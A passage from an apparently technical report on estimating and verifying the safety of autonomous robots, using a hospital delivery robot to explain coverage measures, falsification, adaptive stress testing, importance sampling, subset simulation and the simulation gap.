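Many failures need several conditions at once. Suppose a tester describes a meeting by the person's gait, the floor and where the person is looking, with two values for each. That makes eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Gait | Floor | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | Dry | Up |
| 2 | Steady | Wet | Down |
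| 3 | Walking frame | Dry | Down |
| 4 | Walking frame | Wet | Up |

This kind of table is called a covering array. A walking frame appears with a wet floor in test 4 and with lowered eyes in test 3. No test combines all three, although that is probably the most dangerous of the eight combinations.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each give

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

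full combinations, but only

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720$$

pairs of values. Each test includes 45 pairs, one for every pair of factors, so the minimum is 16 tests. In practice a few dozen are enough, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate them. Thirty tests that cover every pair would still leave more than 99.99 percent of the full combinations untried.

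How much this matters depends on how many conditions a failure needs. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few interacting factors. If the planner fails whenever the floor is wet and the load is heavy, a pairwise set will include that case. The lobby collision needs at least three conditions: the person is walking towards the robot, she is looking down, and the robot is at top speed. Three factors with four values each have 64 combinations, and a pairwise set of 30 tests can include at most 30 of them, so it could easily miss this one.

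The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the world into factors, a point that *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes about tests of image-and-text models. If the hospital's tester merges direction and gaze into one factor with 16 values, every pairwise set must combine each of those values with each robot speed. The set is then certain to include the lobby case, but it needs at least 64 tests.

Each value usually stands for a range, and one test tries only one point in it. For example, "slow walker" might be defined as anyone moving at less than 0.7 metres per second. If the planner starts to brake at a gap of 0.4 metres, the robot will stop before it meets a person approaching at 0.05 metres per second, but it will still be moving when it hits someone approaching at 0.6 metres per second. A tester who happened to choose the lower speed would mark the whole range as covered. *A Survey on the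 Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which testers first choose combinations of ranges and then sample exact numbers within them, often according to how frequently they occur in the real world. Testing values just above and below each boundary would also help, but Chur and colleagues found no robotics papers on this method.

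*SeqTG* (2026) reports that two widely used tools needed about 40 percent of their tests to cover the final 10 percent of pairs in 100 randomly generated configurations. A tester who stops at 90 percent runs far fewer tests but leaves out 72 of the hospital's 720 pairs, and should read through those to see whether any is dangerous.

### Situation coverage

Alexander and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by the robot's surroundings instead of its code. The tester lists the situations the robot could meet, and situation coverage is the share of them that the tests include. The tester can count objects on the map, such as a parked bed, or events during the run, such as the robot overtaking the bed. Counting events makes tests harder to plan, but it excludes a bed in a corridor that the robot never enters.

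A full situation coverage score means the robot has been in every listed situation at least once. The score is only as useful as the list, and it treats all cases within a situation as equivalent. Unrealistic tests can also score highly. In the driving simulations of *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), road users who moved at random produced high situation coverage simply because they behaved differently in every run.

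Rob Alexander of the University of York and several co-authors have tested whether systematic coverage finds more faults than random generation. Hawkins and Alexander put seven faults, one at a time, into a simple simulated car. They divided the car's situations into 216 cells, using three distances with six levels each. The systematic method ran a randomly generated map only if it fell into an empty cell, while the random method ran every map it generated. With equal computing time, the systematic method filled about 80 percent of the cells and the random method 36 percent, but both found all seven faults. In further runs, differences in coverage accounted for only 17 percent of the variation in how often the tests revealed a fault.

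Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the comparison to a more realistic simulator. Their car crossed a T-junction 100 times with each method and crashed 30 times under both. They then added three faults, one at a time, and counted the extra crashes:

| Fault in the car's software | Extra crashes, random | Extra crashes, systematic |
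|---|---|---|
| Needs near-certainty before it recognises a car | 39 | 28 |
| Ignores cars away from the centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| Reacts only to very close cars | 10 | 7 |

Random generation did better each time, though even the largest gap could arise by chance about one time in ten. Proma and Alexander suspected that these faults were too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with milder versions. They expected the systematic method to do better this time, but random generation did better again. With one of the milder faults, the systematic tests produced fewer crashes than with no fault at all, which shows how noisy such counts are.

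A different group reached a similar result with a robot arm. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), testing every cell of a grid gave about the same failure rate as random testing. Random tests produced slightly more failures, perhaps because they could also land between the grid's fixed points.

These experiments give no reason to expect a grid to find more faults, but they used simple software, and the York faults were few and mostly easy to trigger. A grid is better for diagnosis. Tahir and Alexander used one to test each of 12 junction situations about equally often, so they could compare the failure rates. With random generation, some situations had so few runs that their failure rate came out at 100 percent.

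To estimate residual risk from an evenly filled grid, an assessor has to weight each situation's failure rate by how often the situation occurs. Suppose the robot harms only walkers who are looking down, and such walkers appear in half the hospital's tests but in only 1 in 1,000 meetings on the ward. The unweighted rate of harm in the tests will then be 500 times the true rate on the ward.

### From a grid to a failure probability

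*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models how one situation leads to another. The vehicle patrols a warehouse, and four yes-or-no factors describe its situation: whether it is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a person is present, and whether another vehicle is present. These give 16 possible situations, but the case study assumes that the tests never produced the four that combine a door with an obstacle, which leaves 12.

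Test data supply the probability of each change of situation in one step. When nothing is nearby, the vehicle has a 0.85 chance of staying in that situation, 0.05 of meeting another vehicle, 0.03 of meeting a person, 0.06 of passing through a door and 0.01 of failing. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one. The chance $F_k(s)$ of failing within $k$ steps of situation $s$ is

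$$F_k(s) = p(s,\text{fail}) + \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,F_{k-1}(s')$$

where $p$ is the probability of a one-step change, the sum runs over the 12 situations, and $F_0 = 0$. With nothing nearby, the chance of failure is 0.01 after one step. After two steps it is at least 0.024, because the vehicle may by then have met another vehicle or a person, and its chance of failing in those situations is 0.076 or 0.07 per step.

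A model checker repeats this calculation for every starting situation. The chance of failure in fewer than ten steps ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and was 0.20 with nothing nearby. Oddly, it was highest when only one other vehicle was nearby, and lowest when an obstacle, a person and another vehicle were all present.

The case study illustrates the method well, but its numbers are not evidence about a real vehicle. It does not give the number of test runs behind each probability, so readers cannot judge how precise the probabilities are. If the 0.01 came from one failure in 100 steps, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.0003 to 0.054. Proma and colleagues also acknowledge that the model leaves out rare but dangerous situations if the tests never produce them. Common situations can be missing too. Beds are often parked in ward doorways, but this combines a door with an obstacle, so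 a hospital that copied their grid would have no estimate for it.

Updating the model while the system is in service may help. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026), Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues recalculate the model's probabilities while a simulated ship is under way and make the ship avoid the highest-risk situations. This brought the predicted risk back within its limits in 14 of 20 disturbed cases.

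### Neuron coverage for trained networks

Code coverage is of little use for a trained network because the network runs much the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 58 and 84 percent of the neurons in three networks. Researchers have since proposed more than a dozen variants, many of which appear in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). Some variants divide each neuron's output into ranges and count how many ranges the tests reach.

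The analogy with code coverage is weak. If no test runs a statement, the tests cannot reveal an error in it. A single neuron rarely has a separate function as a statement does, and whether a network recognises a patient depends on many neurons together. Noisy scans from an empty corridor might activate most of them without testing whether the network recognises a patient.

Experiments mostly confirm this doubt. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images and compared a coverage measure with the share of adversarial images (images altered to fool the network) in each set. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the images that cause errors. Five other measures also lacked a clear positive correlation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*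 (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage metrics "are not a good indicator of fault detection".

Some evidence supports using neuron coverage to find new tests. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that searches driven by coverage uncovered defects less effectively than searches that use the network's gradients to find harmful changes to an input. But retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven searches, so the two approaches may expose different weaknesses. If a network replaced the hospital's planner, the manufacturer could reasonably use neuron coverage to generate extra tests, but a high score should not count as support for claim B.

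### Estimating what the logs have missed

All these measures compare the tests with a list that somebody drew up. The Good-Turing method uses the logs to estimate how much is missing from that list. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it originated in his wartime work with Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher.

Suppose the hospital sorts 10,000 logged encounters into kinds, such as "adult with a walking frame, in a lift lobby", and 37 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen is

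$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{37}{10{,}000} = 0.37\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ the number of encounters. To see why, remove one encounter from the log and check whether its kind still appears among the other 9,999. For 37 of the 10,000 encounters it does not, so each of these would have been new if it had come last.

At a share of 0.37 percent, about 355 of the fleet's 96,000 daily meetings would be of an unseen kind, as would 14,800 of the 4 million meetings that correspond to 100,000 operating hours. One harmful contact among those 14,800 would use up the hospital's entire allowance.

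The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Encounters in hospital logs can easily violate this assumption. If a school class visits on one day and meets the robots 30 times, "group of children" does not count as a kind seen once, although all 30 encounters came from a single event, so the estimate is too low. The estimate also stops applying when a new ward opens or the planner starts taking different routes.

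The result depends heavily on how finely the assessor sorts the encounters. If they all count as one kind, "meeting a person", no encounter after the first is new, whereas if each is its own kind, the estimate is 100 percent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each addition raised the estimated share of use for which they had too few examples. The hospital should therefore decide on its kinds of encounter before it counts them, and separate cases only where the difference could change what the robot does.

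Even a sound estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that such results do not give the probability of any particular unseen event. The hospital cannot learn from them how often a child on a scooter will appear, or whether the robot would stop for one.

### What testers in industry do

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker that already builds scenarios from real driving data and uses coverage to guide its testing. Its staff drew up 12 open questions, half of them about completeness, including which coverage measures to use and how much testing is enough. The two they rated most important are how to test systems in which one network does the whole driving task, and how to argue that such testing is complete.

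The researchers searched for papers on these two questions and selected 17 from 1,389. Sixteen present ways to generate dangerous scenarios, half of them by automated search, and only one deals with completeness. The practitioners considered most of the methods promising. They particularly liked one that computes the hardest situations a car could still handle, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit. They also saw the value of testing with unusual patterns on pedestrians' clothes, since they knew of cases where clothing colour had made a system miss a person.

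They complained mainly about realism. For example, they doubted that a real camera would ever record the pixel changes that one method adds to its images. They also said that even simple scenarios need many parameters, and that studies often don't make clear which ones they include. Some methods chain together too many tools to fit into the company's process. Many of the company's scenarios are also recordings, which its testers cannot freely change.

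Even with the one paper on completeness, the practitioners had no way to set a coverage target, know what level is achievable, measure coverage meaningfully or relate it to safety. These are the views of a single company, but the hospital's assessor has the same problem, because there is no published threshold for the amount of coverage that claim B needs. She can instead ask the manufacturer to list the situations and pairs that the tests left out, estimate how often each occurs on the wards and give a reason for omitting it.

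## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

The planner's most dangerous scenario may be one that nobody has listed. In falsification, a computer searches for it by running thousands of simulated meetings and steering each new one towards danger. A successful search proves that a breach can happen in the simulator, but it doesn't show how often breaches happen. Claim B allows 1 breach per 1,000 hours, which is 1 in 40,000 meetings if each robot has 40 meetings an hour.

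*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. An assessor who confuses the two might reject a planner for breaking the requirement in one bizarre scenario even though it satisfies claim B, or accept a planner that survived a long search even though it doesn't.

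### Turning a requirement into a margin

A search has to know which of two safe runs came closer to a breach. The hospital's speed requirement gives the robot 0.65 seconds to slow to 0.25 metres per second or less after a person ahead comes within 1 metre. For each simulated meeting, the tester can therefore compute a margin

$$m = 0.25 - v_d$$

where $v_d$ is the robot's speed at the deadline. A positive margin means that the robot met the requirement with some speed to spare, and a negative one is a breach. If people come within 1 metre several times in one run, the smallest margin counts.

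Corso and colleagues call this quantity robustness. Testers can compute it for any requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For an "always" requirement, robustness is the smallest margin over the run, and for an "eventually" requirement it is the largest. When two requirements are joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two margins. If one margin is a speed and the other a distance, one may dominate the result unless the tester rescales them first.

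The simulator should compute the margin from the person's true position. If it uses the detector's output instead, it never counts a person the detector misses as "within 1 metre", so it gives the worst kind of failure a perfect score.

### Lowering the margin step by step

The simplest search changes one scenario slightly, runs it and keeps the change if the margin falls. Suppose the robot is moving at speed $v_0$ when the patient comes within 1 metre, reacts after a delay $\tau$ and then brakes at $b$. Its speed at the deadline is

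$$v_d = v_0 - b\,(0.65 - \tau)$$

as long as it has not stopped by then. A short search might go like this:

| Run | Speed $v_0$ (m/s) | Delay $\tau$ (s) | Braking $b$ (m/s²) | Margin (cm/s) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20 | Start here |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Keep |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | Go back to run 3 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −4.5 | Breach |

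The robot brakes less sharply in run 3 because the floor is freshly polished. In run 5 the walking frame also hides the patient's legs from one scan, which doubles the delay. At this speed, neither condition causes a breach by itself. A simulator that reported only "pass" or "fail" would have given the first four runs the same result, so the search would have had no differences between them to guide it.

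A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. It may reach the worst frontal encounter, find that every small change makes the meeting safer, and never try the doorway where the robot does hit people. Simulated annealing reduces this problem by sometimes accepting a worse scenario, with probability

$$e^{-\beta\,\Delta m}$$

where $\Delta m$ is the rise in the margin and $\beta$ is a setting that the search usually raises as it goes on. With $\beta$ at 0.2 per centimetre per second, the search would accept run 4 with a probability of 37 percent.

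An evolutionary search works on a population of scenarios. It might start with 50 random meetings, keep the ones with the lowest margins and combine them, for example by taking the floor from one and the patient's path from another. It then makes random changes to the resulting scenarios and repeats the process. Corso and colleagues point out that such algorithms are not guaranteed to find the worst case, although they have worked well when a scenario has very many inputs. When each run takes a lot of time or computation, Bayesian optimisation can be a better choice. It fits a statistical model to the margins so far and uses it to pick the next run, but the usual model works poorly with many parameters or many runs.

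All these methods become harder to use when people can change their behaviour during the run. If a simulated patient chooses among five moves every half second, a ten-second meeting has $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of moves.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing builds the scenario one move at a time and looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why likelihood matters: an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a search that ignores probability will keep returning collisions that no driver could avoid. Applied to the hospital robot, their method would work as follows:

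1. Start the simulator with the patient a few metres from the robot.
2. At each time step, let a learning program choose a disturbance, such as the patient's next move. Add the logarithm of that disturbance's probability to the program's score.
3. If the run ends in a failure, add a large bonus. If it ends safely, subtract the distance by which the robot missed the patient.
4. Repeat, so that the program learns which choices lead to high scores.

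Adding the logarithms of the step probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure scores highest. Suppose the patient lunges at the robot in one failure path, with step probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5, and keeps walking with her eyes down in another, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. The products are 0.00025 and 0.192, and the log scores are −8.3 and −1.7. The higher score steers the program toward the second path, which is also more useful for an engineer to fix.

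Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state was hidden, so the search worked by choosing the simulator's random seeds. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

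A near collision meant two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found none. Several failures occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to react. In some three-aircraft cases, the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they kept approaching each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. Most of the other cases involved manoeuvres that pilots rarely make.

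These rates measure how often the search finds a failure, not how often failures occur. The 18 percent is the share of starting positions from which the search found a near collision. In about 6 million random encounters drawn from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later prototype had near collisions in 1.7 of every 10,000, about a thousandth of that share. The search also reports a likelihood for each path, for instance $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of the altitude crossings. This is a probability density, which can be used to rank paths but does not give the total probability of all the paths that end in failure.

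The team also searched for flights on which only one of the two systems failed. Using 2,700 starting positions for each case, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor, TCAS. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's replacement in September 2018. The hospital could use the same kind of search to compare an updated planner with the old one. Practitioners at the carmaker that Song and colleagues worked with thought a related method, which searches for scenarios where two software versions behave differently, could support their regression tests.

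Adaptive stress testing is still in use. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train simulated ships to provoke collisions with a vessel that runs collision-avoidance software. They penalise abrupt changes of course to keep the attacking ships' behaviour plausible, and give the learning program a memory because it lacks access to the simulator's full state. The trained attackers were effective in different kinds of encounter and could also be adapted to work against another version of the software.

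### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or the search had missed a failure. A longer search reduces this doubt by an unknown amount. If 10,000 encounters drawn at random from the operational profile produce no breach, an assessor can calculate an upper limit on the breach rate. She cannot do this with 10,000 runs chosen by a search, because they do not represent the encounters the robots will have.

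Some failures also can't be found by following a shrinking margin. Suppose a programming error makes the robot ignore people for one second after a lift door jams. The margin stays at 20 centimetres per second in every neighbouring scenario and turns negative only when a person steps forward during that second. The search therefore does no better than picking scenarios at random.

A search that finds one failure may miss others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that falsification tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that common methods usually cover a limited part of the failure space. The manufacturer should therefore repair the failures a search finds and treat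 a search that finds none as weak support for claim B.

### Plain random simulation

The most direct way to estimate the breach probability $B$ is to draw $n$ meetings from the operational profile, simulate them and count the breaches. The count varies from one batch to the next, and the standard error of the estimate, as a share of $B$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-B}{nB}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nB}}$$

Suppose the true probability is 1 in 100,000, below the limit of 1 in 40,000. A relative error of 10 percent requires $nB = 100$, so the assessor needs 10 million runs. With only 100,000 runs, she would expect one breach and have a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

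The simulator's speed determines whether 10 million runs are practical. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) report about 2 seconds a run for a simulated four-legged robot and 83 seconds for a photorealistic simulation of a robot arm. One computer would need nearly eight months to complete 10 million runs of the first and 26 years for the second. A hundred computers would finish the faster job in less than three days, so a manufacturer with a simple planner and a fast simulator may not need a more sophisticated method. But it would have to repeat the job after each software change, and checking the fleet's target of 1 harmful contact in 4 million meetings to the same precision would take 400 million runs.

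He and colleagues suggest reducing the work by proving safety for one set of scenarios and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered 90 percent of the hospital's meetings, such as those with people who stand still, all the breaches would fall in the remaining 10 percent. Breaches would be ten times as common there as in the full set, so 1 million runs would be enough.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the tests and then corrects for this in the calculation. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in the operational profile and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests, and let $f(x)$ be 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the breach probability unchanged:

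$$B = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the tests in which each breach counts with a weight of $w = p/q$. The estimate from $n$ runs is therefore

$$\hat{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i)$$

Take the earlier example in which only walkers who are looking down are at risk. They make up 1 in 1,000 meetings and 1 in 100 of those ends in a breach, so $B$ is 1 in 100,000. The assessor gives these walkers half of her 10,000 tests, so each of their breaches has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. She can expect 50 breaches, and the estimate is

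$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The relative error is about 14 percent. Plain simulation would need some 5 million runs for the same precision.

Corso and colleagues derive the ideal test distribution, which contains only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Sampling from it would give the exact failure probability. Nobody can construct it, because that requires knowing every failure and their total probability in advance. Practical methods approximate it by running some tests, shifting the distribution towards the ones that came closest to failure, and repeating. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems* also makes the distribution of the next disturbance depend on the current state of the simulation.

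### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. If a breach means a margin below zero, every breach also has a margin below 4, below 8 and so on. Its probability is therefore a product

$$B = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_2)\,P(F_4 \mid F_3)\,P(F_5 \mid F_4)$$

where each $F_i$ is the event that the margin falls below the $i$-th threshold, and $F_5$ is the breach itself. If each factor is 0.1, $B$ is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Estimating a probability of 0.1 takes far fewer runs than estimating one of 0.00001.

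*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026), a work on the design of structures, sets the method out as an algorithm, and *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) explains how the samples themselves fix the thresholds. For the hospital robot, the steps would be:

1. Simulate 1,000 meetings from the operational profile and rank them by margin. The 100 lowest set the first threshold, say 20 centimetres per second.
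2. Make small random changes to those 100 meetings and run the results. Accept less likely meetings less often, so that the sample keeps the proportions of the profile, and reject any whose margin is above the threshold. After a rejection, count the old meeting again. Continue until there are 1,000 meetings below the threshold.
3. Use the 100 lowest of these to set the next threshold, and repeat.
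4. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 meetings are breaches, and use their actual share as the last factor.

The first level takes 1,000 runs. Each of the other four reuses 100 and adds 900, so the total is 4,600. If the samples within a level were independent, each factor would have a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 9.5\%$$

and the error of the product would be $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, about 21 percent. Plain simulation needs 2.2 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because each meeting in the later levels is a slightly changed copy of another. If 1,000 such copies are worth only 250 independent samples, the error rises to 39 percent.

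The method's advantage over plain simulation grows as failures become rarer. *SCARCE* (2026) shows that the number of runs the method needs rises with the logarithm of $1/B$, whereas plain simulation needs runs in proportion to $1/B$. Making the failure ten times rarer adds one more level of 900 runs. *SCARCE* also stresses that the last threshold must coincide with the real failure. If the margin came from the detector's output, the method would estimate the probability of the wrong event.

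### Missing a whole region of failures

Suppose the planner has a second weakness. One in 5,000 meetings is with a child on a scooter, and 1 in 4 of those ends in a breach. These meetings add 5 breaches per 100,000 meetings to the 1 from walkers looking down. The true rate is therefore 6 per 100,000, or 2.4 per 1,000 hours, and claim B is false.

An assessor who doesn't know about the scooters runs the same 10,000 importance-sampling tests as before. Half involve walkers looking down, and half involve everyone else in their usual proportions. She can expect only one test to include a scooter. There is a 78 percent chance that no scooter test ends in a breach. In that case, she will report about 1 breach per 100,000 meetings, which is a sixth of the true rate, with a narrow 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3.

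In the other 22 percent of cases, at least one scooter breach turns up. Each has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of the other breaches, so a single one raises the estimate to 21 per 100,000. The estimator is right on average because these less common overestimates balance the more common underestimates, but an assessor usually runs it only once and will probably get an underestimate. If she had tested only walkers looking down, even the average would have been wrong, because the method requires that $q$ give every possible failure some chance of appearing.

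Subset simulation can miss the scooters too. There is an 82 percent chance that the first 1,000 meetings include no scooter, and small changes to a meeting with a walking frame will never turn it into one with a scooter. If a scooter appears but passes at a safe distance, the first threshold removes it. Either way, the calculation continues with only walking frames and again gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

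Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe this problem in general terms: when failures lie in several separate regions, the samples can become trapped near one of them and give an inaccurate probability. Karl Breitung had published counterexamples to subset simulation in 2019. Kanjilal and Bect choose the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions, and *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) adapts importance sampling to the same difficulty. Such methods help when the early samples contain some trace of each region, but they would not reveal failures involving something the simulator leaves out, such as scooters.

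### Checking an estimate

The weights give the quickest check on importance sampling. Corso and colleagues recommend looking for large weights or, equivalently, for a small effective sample size, which is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of the breaches is 50 when there are 50 with equal weights. After one scooter breach it falls to 1.1, so the assessor can see that a single run determines her answer. But in the 78 percent of cases with no scooter breach, it stays at 50, and the average weight over all runs is 1, as it should be. Neither check shows a problem in those cases because both use only the runs that happened.

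A natural way to check subset simulation is to repeat the whole calculation with new random numbers. If the repeats disagree, something is wrong, but even if they agree, they may all have missed the same region. For example, the chance that ten repeats all start without a scooter is 14 percent.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* proposes an estimator with a mathematical guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. The simplest such guarantees depend on the largest weight that could occur. With weights of up to 2, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, would require about 74 billion runs to put the hospital's estimate within 1 in 100,000 of the truth with 95 percent confidence. Sharper bounds need fewer runs, but no bound can rule out a large weight that the test distribution allows and the runs have not yet produced.

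Plain random simulation is the most useful check here because it does not depend on where the assessor expects to find failures. If the estimate of 1 breach per 100,000 runs were correct, she would expect 2 breaches in 200,000 runs, but at the true rate she would expect about 12. If she rejects the estimate when she sees 6 or more, she has a 98 percent chance of detecting the missing scooters and a less than 2 percent chance of a false alarm. The check is weaker for rarer failures, and would take many millions of runs for the fleet's target of 1 in 4 million.

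None of these checks tests the operational profile. If walkers looking down make up 1 in 500 meetings instead of 1 in 1,000, the true rate of breaches involving them is twice the estimate, but the weights will be the same. He et al. therefore add two errors to the sampling error when they bound the residual risk, one for the model of the surroundings and one for the difference between the simulated and the physical robot.

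### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

The best-known use of these ideas in robotics is a 2023 study in which Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test automated vehicles. These simulated vehicles drove normally most of the time but made dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, and the researchers weighted the results to correct the crash rate for the added danger. Ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments to learn from, so they removed the uneventful parts from the training data. They then tested a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks.

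Their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in normal simulated traffic. At the lower figure, the 10 million runs for the hospital planner would fall to 10,000. Feng expects the approach to help validate medical robots too (Michigan Engineering, 2023), but the speed-up may not carry over. It depends on attackers that have learned all the manoeuvres that matter and on a good model of ordinary behaviour, which Feng's group could build from large records of human driving. A hospital has far less data on how patients move around robots.

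### Searching for different kinds of failure

Some recent search methods are designed to find many different failures instead of many copies of one. Parashar and colleagues assume that the tester has a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, and can run only a few tests on the target system. In each round, their method first selects candidate scenarios unlike those already tested. It then predicts which of these will fail, using the stand-in's results corrected with the target's results so far. Finally, it groups the predicted failures and tests one from each group.

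They tried it on four tasks and found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and rival search methods did. In the driving task, they could run 170 tests of a motion planner, 20 of them random, with each scenario described by 384 numbers. In the manipulation task, a robot arm had to grasp and lift an object in two simulators that looked different, and most failures involved visual clutter. In this task, a version of the method that did not seek variety did about as well as random sampling.

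For the four-legged Unitree Go2, the budget was 30 tests, 10 of them random. A test counted as a failure if the robot strayed too far from its commanded speed. About 60 percent of the method's tests were failures, compared with 50 percent for BAMS, a rival method. These figures come from only two repetitions and varied by about 10 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer for the most severe failures, which made up 20 percent of the method's tests and none of BAMS's.

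The fourth task looked for vehicles that a perception system missed in real driving images, with synthetic copies of the scenes as the stand-in. Parashar and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Tests revealing a failure | Tests revealing a severe failure | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Seeks variety only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
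| Seeks likely failures only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Ignores the stand-in | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |

The version that sought only likely failures found the most, but they were bunched together and few were severe. An engineer who wants a quick example to debug might prefer it. An assessor who worries about missed regions should accept fewer failures in exchange for more variety. The stand-in helped here because its results correlated moderately, at about 0.5, with the predictions for the target. It added little in the driving task, where the correlation was only 0.15.

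Variety, like coverage, depends on how the tester describes a scenario, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge. If the description leaves out scooters, the method will treat a child on one as a fast walker and may not test that case.

The failures that a search finds can improve an estimate of the failure rate in service, although the percentages in the table are not themselves such rates. Suppose a search reveals the scooter problem, and the assessor then gives scooters a tenth of her 10,000 importance-sampling tests while keeping half for walkers looking down. She can expect 250 breaches with scooters and 50 with these walkers, each with a weight of 0.002. Her estimate becomes 6 breaches per 100,000 meetings, with a relative error of about 6 percent, and the planner does not meet claim B.

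## Checking simulation against the physical robot

An estimate of 6 breaches per 100,000 simulated meetings counts against claim B only if the physical robot behaves like the simulated one. Because of the simulation gap, a simulation can miss failures that the physical robot would have or show failures that it wouldn't, and an assessor has to run the physical robot to find out which.

### Sources of the gap

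Chur and colleagues list friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the causes. Timing and the behaviour of simulated people matter too. Several small errors can add up to a large one. In the second run of the earlier search, the simulated robot was driving at 0.7 metres per second and met the speed requirement with 10 centimetres per second to spare. The physical robot might differ in three ways:

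| Difference on the physical robot | Margin (cm/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Polished floor reduces braking to 0.9 m/s² | 4.5 |
| Walking frame hides the patient's legs from one scan, adding 0.1 s | 0 |
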